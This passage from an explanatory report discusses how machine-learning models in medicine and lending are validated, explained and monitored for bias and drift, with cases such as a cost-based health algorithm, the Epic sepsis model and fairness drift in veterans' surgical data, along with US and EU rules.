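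An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Defenders of validation can reply that the model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who should get that care. They are right, but reading the model revealed the danger without harming anyone, while a trial of the model for that purpose could have revealed it only after some patients with asthma had gone without treatment.

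Cinà and colleagues argue that doctors could make similar discoveries during everyday use if the inputs have a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that a patient's weight and blood sugar drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense and report it if it doesn't. Heatmaps are less useful, because a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Cinà and colleagues also claim, without giving figures, that developers discard the vast majority of models before the testing stage because explanations show that they are clinically implausible. If they are right, explanations prevent many expensive trials, although developers who screen models this way may also reject good ones that use suppressor variables.

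In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) include explanations in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in its setting. Safety engineers normally write down requirements and check that the system meets them, but nobody can state every requirement in advance for a model that helps decide when to take patients off a ventilator. An explanation lets clinicians check whether the model's predictions rest on sensible factors. Jia and colleagues conclude that this evidence is valuable but not enough to assure safety.

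Critics of explanation mostly accept this use. Babic and colleagues grant that explanations can help researchers generate hypotheses to test. Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy, recommend using explanations during development but not to build users' trust (*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, 2023). In their projects, some users preferred the simplified explanation to the model itself, although the explanation was much less accurate. The dispute is mainly about whether an explanation should count as evidence when someone decides to approve or trust a finished model.

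For that decision, Mayo suggests asking whether a method could have found the fault. An explanation that had no chance of revealing bias does not support a claim that the model is unbiased. The same standard applies to validation, and the accuracy test on pneumonia patients would not have met it.

### Whether people are owed reasons

A patient or loan applicant may want reasons even from a model that has passed every test. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defends this claim for decisions that doctors and patients make together. In an example he borrows, an AI system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor knows that the system is accurate and can list the side effects, but can't tell her why it ranks this treatment above less drastic ones. Holm argues that she therefore lacks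 information she needs to make an informed choice. A statistic also can't settle whether the treatment is worth the harm to her, because that depends on what she values.

He limits the claim to shared decisions and accepts that a doctor may sometimes rely on a validated system without an explanation. Validation could also give the woman some of what she lacks, such as information on how patients like her fared after each treatment. But she may want to question the recommendation, for example because the system relied on an outdated scan, and outcome statistics for other patients don't help her do that.

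If a doctor is entitled to reasons, post hoc explanations can mislead her, since an unfaithful one would give a reason that played no part in the recommendation. Holm responds that simplified scientific models, such as the ideal gas law, explain real phenomena without being completely accurate. He adds that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models. If so, the explanation itself needs validation before the doctor can rely on it.

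His argument is a reason to give people explanations, but it doesn't make those explanations evidence of fairness or robustness. A lender can owe a refused applicant an explanation of the decision and also owe the public a comparison of approval rates, and meeting one obligation doesn't meet the other.

### When cost stood in for need

Many faults in a model come from choices developers make before there is anything to explain. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score entered the extra-care programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

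The researchers obtained scores, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who entered automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

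The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from its label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. The developers had chosen each patient's medical costs in the following year as a measure of need. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers to care that often accompany poverty, and to problems in how the health system treats Black patients.

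Accurate predictions of cost can be unfair. In an invented example, each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. Even if every prediction is exactly right, a White patient qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five.

The real algorithm passed the test that its developers would naturally have run. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs the following year, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. Feature attribution would probably not have revealed the bias either, since it could correctly have reported that past costs and diagnoses drove the score and that race was not an input. The researchers found the bias by comparing the score with illness instead of cost. Validation succeeded here only because someone questioned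 whether cost was the right target. A more thorough test of the cost predictions would just have confirmed that they were good.

To see how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-condition model. The chronic-condition model was worse at predicting costs, with patients in its top 3% accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model.

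The new label counts recorded conditions, so it may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. If missed illnesses are more common among Black patients, the label still understates their need.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors saw patients' records as well as their scores, but 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, close to the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have given. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

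### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Even with a good label, developers can get different models from the same data and the same procedure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data like the training data. In symbols, let R(f) be the average error of model f on such data. The procedure is underspecified if the set

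F* = all models f with R(f) close to the lowest achievable

contains many models. Which of them the developer gets can depend on arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The held-out test can't distinguish them, because all the models in F* do well on it.

For example, suppose every high-income applicant in a lender's past data also has a savings account with the lender, and nobody else does. One training run produces a model that approves people with high incomes, and another produces one that approves people with savings accounts. The two models make identical decisions on the test data. The lender then starts taking applications from customers of other banks. Half of these applicants have high incomes, and none have a savings account with the lender. The income model approves half of them, and the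 savings model approves none. If most of the new applicants belong to group B, chance differences between training runs also determine how the lender treats that group.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem in which a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Because the marks helped predict the diagnosis, the most accurate model on that data had to use them, and every well-trained model would share the fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound model can be just as accurate as a bad one. The developer can therefore get a sound model without giving up accuracy, but has no assurance of getting one.

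D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained models that differed only in choices such as the random seed, confirmed that the models performed equally well on ordinary held-out data, and then gave them three types of stress test.

| Stress test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Compares performance across parts of the test data | Error rates by skin type |
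| Shifted | Tests on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way | Noisy photographs |
| Contrastive | Changes one input and checks how the output responds | The same application with one detail changed |

There was evidence of underspecification in every application, and it affected both robustness and fairness. The models differed from each other, whereas a uniform drop in performance would have suggested a mismatch between the training data and the test.

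An explanation could help here, because a correct account of the two lending models would show that one uses income and the other uses savings. A contrastive test that removes the savings account would show the same thing. Either result applies only to the model examined, so a lender that retrains its model every quarter has to repeat the stress tests every quarter, even if the data and code are almost unchanged.

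### Data, records and independent challenge

Data collection can prevent weaknesses in a model before training begins. The COVID-19 models, for example, would have been far less likely to learn shortcuts if their developers had collected positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals. An explanation method can at best reveal such a problem once the model has been trained.

Outsiders can check these choices only if someone has recorded them. Rozario and Čevora argue that transparency about code and training data does more for trust than explanations, because it allows people other than the developer to validate the model. In banking, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, recommends that banks start development with a clear statement of the model's purpose, keep an inventory of models, and maintain documentation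 that helps them track exceptions and recommendations. If the health algorithm's records had listed its purpose as "finding the sickest patients" and its label as "total cost", a reviewer would have had an obvious reason to ask whether cost measures sickness.

The guidance calls such questioning "effective challenge". It means critical analysis by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence in the organisation to get the model changed. If reviewers lack that influence, the model may go into use despite the faults they find.

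Obermeyer and colleagues had expertise, independence and a level of access that outside researchers rarely get. They could examine the algorithm's inputs, predictions and label, along with patients' later outcomes. Without the label, they could have documented the gap but only guessed at its cause. Banks that buy models may also lack access, since a vendor may withhold code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve and its partners still expect banks to validate vendor models as part of sound practice.

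### Where the rules place explanation

The US guidance, known as SR 26-2, dates from April 17, 2026 and replaces guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7. It divides validation into three components:

- **Conceptual soundness** covers the model's design, assumptions, data and testing during development.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened in the real world.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

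The agencies discuss explanation only under conceptual soundness. They note that evaluating a model's theory matters for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore use SHAP as part of its evidence that a model's design makes sense, or compare the model with others instead, but it still needs to check outcomes.

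The guidance is of limited use for fairness because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and does not mention discrimination. If the loan model's postcode rule is profitable, the 30-point gap between the groups adds to model risk only through costs such as lawsuits or lost customers. Fair-lending law still applies, and the agencies note that they may act on violations of law that result from poor management of model risk.

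The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, systems that produce text or act with some independence, because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would have to decide for itself which controls to apply. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including these systems. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

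The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it also separates explanation from the other two properties. For systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that score people's credit or screen job applicants, the main duties are in different articles:

| Article | Duty of the system's provider |
|---|---|
| 10 | Examine training, validation and test data for possible biases and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them |
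| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it consistent over the system's life |

A provider that meets Article 13 with clear instructions and good explanations still has to meet Articles 10 and 15. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that made the decision must provide this explanation.

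The duties in Articles 10, 13 and 15 do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

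## Monitoring after deployment

A validation result describes how a model performs on the population used to test it. The population can change while the model stays the same, so a result that was correct at launch can become wrong. Monitoring means repeating the measurements after deployment, and SR 26-2 counts it as part of validation.

In the loan model, suppose rents rise and the share of group B with a favoured postcode falls from 20% to 10%. The lender still approves every high earner and every low earner with a favoured postcode, so it now approves 55% of group B instead of 60%. Group A's approval rate stays at 90%, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's falls from 0.67 to 0.61.

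Explanations of individual decisions don't change if SHAP keeps comparing applicants with the original average score of 0.55. A refused applicant still gets −0.20 for income and −0.15 for postcode. If the lender updates the average, postcode's attribution shrinks to −0.135, because fewer applicants now have a favoured postcode. Postcode would then seem to matter slightly less in each refusal, although it now causes more refusals.

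### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in their relation to outcomes, that can make the model worse. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labelled Truth Data*, a thesis by Mougan Navarro (2025), covers three types of drift. In the table, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Fewer people in group B have a favoured postcode, but each type of applicant repays as often as before |
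| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | More applicants default, but defaulters have the same mix of incomes and postcodes as before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Often P(X) | A large employer closes, and its well-paid former staff default more often than other high earners used to |

The type of drift determines the remedy. Suppose the overall default rate rises from 20% to 30% through label shift alone. The odds of default rise from 1:4 to 3:7, a factor of 12/7. Every applicant's odds rise by the same factor, so someone whose risk was 10% now has a risk of 16%. The lender's predictions are all too low, but they still rank applicants in the right order, so the lender can rescale them without training a new model. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes the same pattern in hospitals, where a model moved to a new site may still separate high-risk from low-risk patients while its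 probabilities become wrong. After a concept shift, the ranking may also be wrong, and the lender needs new data on who repays.

### The population stability index

Lenders often monitor inputs because they have them as soon as people apply. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each category during development, pᵢ, with the share now, qᵢ:

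PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If half of the applicants had a high income during development and 70% do now, the index is

(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a higher value signals a major change. These cutoffs are conventions and don't measure harm, as four changes to the loan model show.

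| Change since development | PSI | Ratio of approval rates (originally 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| High earners rise from 50% to 70% of both groups | 0.17 for income | 0.81 |
| Favoured postcodes fall from 20% to 10% of group B | 0.01 for postcode | 0.61 |
| The people in group B with favoured postcodes are now all high earners | 0 for both inputs | 0.56 |
| High earners default more often | 0 for both inputs | 0.67 |

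Only the first change would prompt a review, and it raises the ratio above four-fifths. If each type of applicant repays as before, the model's accuracy for each type is also unchanged.

After the second change, the rise in rents, the share of all applicants with a favoured postcode falls only from 50% to 45%, which gives an index of 0.01. Even for group B alone, the index is only 0.08. In the third change, the shares of group B with a high income and with a favoured postcode stay the same, so an index calculated on one input at a time is exactly zero. But no low earner in group B has a favoured postcode any more, and the group's approval rate falls to 50%. The fourth change is concept shift, which no measure of the inputs can detect.

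A lender can catch the second and third changes by comparing approval rates between groups every month, which requires only its decisions and the applicants' groups. To catch the fourth, it needs to know who repaid.

### Late and missing outcomes

Repayment data arrive slowly, and early figures can mislead. Suppose 12% of a lender's loans default, with the defaults spread evenly over two years. Six months after the lender makes a batch of loans, 3% will have defaulted. If the two-year default rate doubles to 24%, 6% will have defaulted at six months, which still looks better than the 12% for older, completed loans. Lenders therefore need to compare batches at the same age.

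A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Under the original loan model, the lender refused 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group B, and 210 of those 400 would have repaid. Suppose better jobs raise that number to 280. The lender now approves only 64% of the people in group B who would repay, down from 70%. Its records of approved borrowers don't change, so monitoring repayment doesn't reveal the drop.

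Approving some refused applicants at random would produce the missing data, but slowly. Approving one in 20 of the 400 would provide data on only 20 people, so the 95% margin of error for the share who repay would be about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the improvement from 52.5% to 70%.

A model's decisions can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop a serious infection, and early treatment prompted by the flags prevents 20 of those cases. The records then show only 20 infections among the flagged patients, so the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will underestimate such patients' risk, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients.

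### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital's independent check found a well-known failure in a deployed clinical model. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that the model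 flagged 33% of the sepsis cases and 12% of its flags were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 hospitalisations with 70 sepsis cases, it would catch 23, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. The quality of monitoring depends on the outcome it tracks, so the choice of label matters here as it did for the health-cost algorithm, whose developers were misled by theirs.

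The model's performance also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 in external tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

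According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

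| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | AUC | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But the right cutoff differs so much between sites that Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's. False alarms also remain common, since staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The 2026 study also audited fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and the audit found no other major disparity.

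Even these results may overstate the new model's performance. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt clinicians to order both, so it could cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues respond that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models, and that staff were already receiving alerts from the old one. This makes it unlikely that the switch suddenly distorted the records, but the old alerts could have affected them in the same way. The study also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

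The software has spread faster than the evidence about it. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally had lower and more variable AUCs in external tests than Epic had reported.

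### Fairness drift

A model can also drift at different rates for different groups, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls fairness drift. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied it in data on 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days. Race was not an input. They measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by race and by sex.

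They ran two versions of each model. One stayed as it was in 2013. The other was corrected whenever an automatic detector found a growing mismatch between predicted risks and observed rates. These updates used the whole population, as is usual in practice. At the start, all three models were more accurate for women than for men, and without updates the gap widened in each.

| Model predicts | Number of updates | Effect of the updates on the accuracy gap between women and men |
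|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital | 6 | Brought it back close to its original size |
| Death | 2 | Slowed its growth |
| Pneumonia | 4 | None |

These outcomes are uncommon, so accuracy mostly reflects how often a model raises a false alarm. Women had fewer false alarms, but the share of cases that the pneumonia model initially caught was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men. Auditors who tracked accuracy alone would have concluded that the models favoured women.

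The pneumonia model also became less accurate for both Black and White patients, and its accuracy fell faster for Black patients. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap between them.

A gap between groups can also shrink because the model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so the difference between the sexes narrowed. Updating the model improved its predictions more for men, who made up about 91% of the cases, and the gap in later years was larger than it would have been without the updates. Someone who monitored only the gap would therefore have preferred the model without updates, even though its predictions were worse.

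Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory and did not correct their trend tests for multiple comparisons. Their findings are still strong evidence against relying on a single fairness test at launch, because fairness gaps moved in several directions and an update that helped one model did not help another.

### Small groups and false alarms

Even this large dataset was too small for some groups. It contained 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients between 2014 and 2023, or about 290 a quarter. At a death rate of 1%, about three of these patients would die each quarter, and chance could easily produce one death in one quarter and five in the next. Davis and colleagues therefore limited their racial comparison to Black and White patients.

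Testing many things at once creates the opposite problem, false alarms. The study made 54 comparisons, covering nine measures for three models and two pairs of groups. A hospital that repeated them every quarter at the usual 5% significance level would expect two or three false alarms each time, even if nothing had changed. A 1% level would cut this to about one every two quarters.

Stricter tests also miss more real changes. Suppose 200 people from group B apply to the lender each month. If their approval rate falls from 60% to 55%, a monthly test at the 5% level has about a 30% chance of raising an alarm, and a test at the 1% level has about a 13% chance. Combining a year of applications would make detection almost certain, but by then the lower rate would have been in effect for a year.

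False alarms can do harm beyond wasting time. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a system that tells radiologists how confident they should be in each output of an AI model, and cautions that needless warnings could add to their mental workload and reduce their trust in the AI. A monitoring plan therefore needs to specify what happens after an alarm. One of the hardest decisions is whether and when a change in fairness justifies pausing a tool, and *Open questions and research gaps* lists it as unresolved.

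### The US medical-device regulator

A manufacturer that detects drift in a medical device may want to update it, but a significant change can require a new submission to the FDA. On August 18, 2025, the agency issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, according to the National Law Review. In such a plan, which is part of the original application, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the plan exactly, according to Mondaq.

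Such plans make it easier to respond to drift, but they will protect fairness only if they include tests for it. The pneumonia updates, which improved the model without closing its racial gap, would have passed a test of overall performance.

The FDA's position on monitoring itself is less settled. Its draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers a device's whole life and is labelled "Not for Implementation". In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the draft addresses monitoring for bias and drift and that the agency was reviewing comments on it. On October 2, 2026, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

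In September 2025 the FDA also requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring, a law firm. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output, and checking for declining performance. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no requirements, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments with competing advice.

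The proposed exchange makes sense only if monitoring would catch problems that earlier testing missed. Price gives reason to doubt this in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, noting that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed and that regular reporting to the FDA doesn't cover problems such as worse performance for particular groups.

### Attributions as an early warning

Explanations can help during the wait for outcomes. Mougan Navarro studies the moment when a model has made predictions about new cases and nobody yet knows the correct answers. Measuring accuracy or equal opportunity at that point is "extremely hard and often impossible", so the thesis instead tracks explanation shift, a change in how the model's predictions are explained. The method compares the attributions for cases from the development period with those for new cases:

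1. Compute the SHAP values for both sets of cases.
2. Train a classifier to tell from the SHAP values which set a case belongs to.
3. Measure the classifier's AUC on cases it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that the attributions look the same as before, and a higher value raises an alarm.

Comparing attributions avoids some needless alarms that an index of the inputs would raise. If the model ignores an input, marginal SHAP gives that input zero for everyone, so changes in it do not affect the comparison. The same applies to changes within a range where the input makes no difference to the score. The lender that caps its income score at 60 thousand gives the same score to incomes of 70 and 90 thousand, so a shift from one to the other would raise the population stability index without changing the attributions. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Mougan Navarro found that explanation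 shift was a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than methods that examine shifts in the data.

Attributions can also reveal a change that an index calculated separately for each input would miss. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan Navarro and five colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a linear model that adds two inputs. The inputs are independent during development and correlated afterwards, but the distribution of each stays the same. Suppose both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new case has the values 1 and 0. Its attributions would have been 1 and 0 during development. If the correlation is now 0.5, they are 1.25 and −0.25.

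That result depends on the version of SHAP. The example uses conditional SHAP, whereas marginal SHAP with the development data as its baseline gives 1 and 0 both times. An organisation that uses attributions for monitoring therefore has to choose the version that suits the changes it wants to detect.

For the loan model, computing the population stability index on attributions instead of inputs doesn't make the rise in rents easier to detect. Postcode's attribution to the score takes only two values, one for each kind of postcode, so its index is 0.01, the same as for postcode itself. But if the lender averages the attributions by group, postcode's average for group B falls from −0.09 to −0.12 as soon as the new applications arrive, while income's stays at zero. Comparing approval rates would reveal the problem just as early, but the attributions also show that it comes from postcode.

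*ShapShift* (2026) develops this use of explanations by applying the Shapley formula to divide the change in a model's average prediction among shifts in the make-up of the population. When the model is a decision tree, the method accounts for the whole change. The loan model is equivalent to a tree that splits applicants by income and then splits low earners by postcode. The 5-point drop in group B's approval rate comes entirely from the second split, because fewer low earners in the group now have a favoured postcode. The lender can therefore study group B's low earners to find out why their mix of postcodes changed.

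An alarm based on attributions does not show that the model has become less accurate or less fair. If high earners rise from 50% to 70% of applicants, the distribution of income's attributions changes as much as the distribution of income itself, yet the approval ratio improves. The model can also become less accurate without triggering an alarm, because SHAP values depend on the model and its inputs, not on whether borrowers repay. If a recession raises the default rate among high earners from 5% to 12% while the same kinds of people apply, the attributions stay the same, and the lender will learn of the change only when borrowers start to miss payments.
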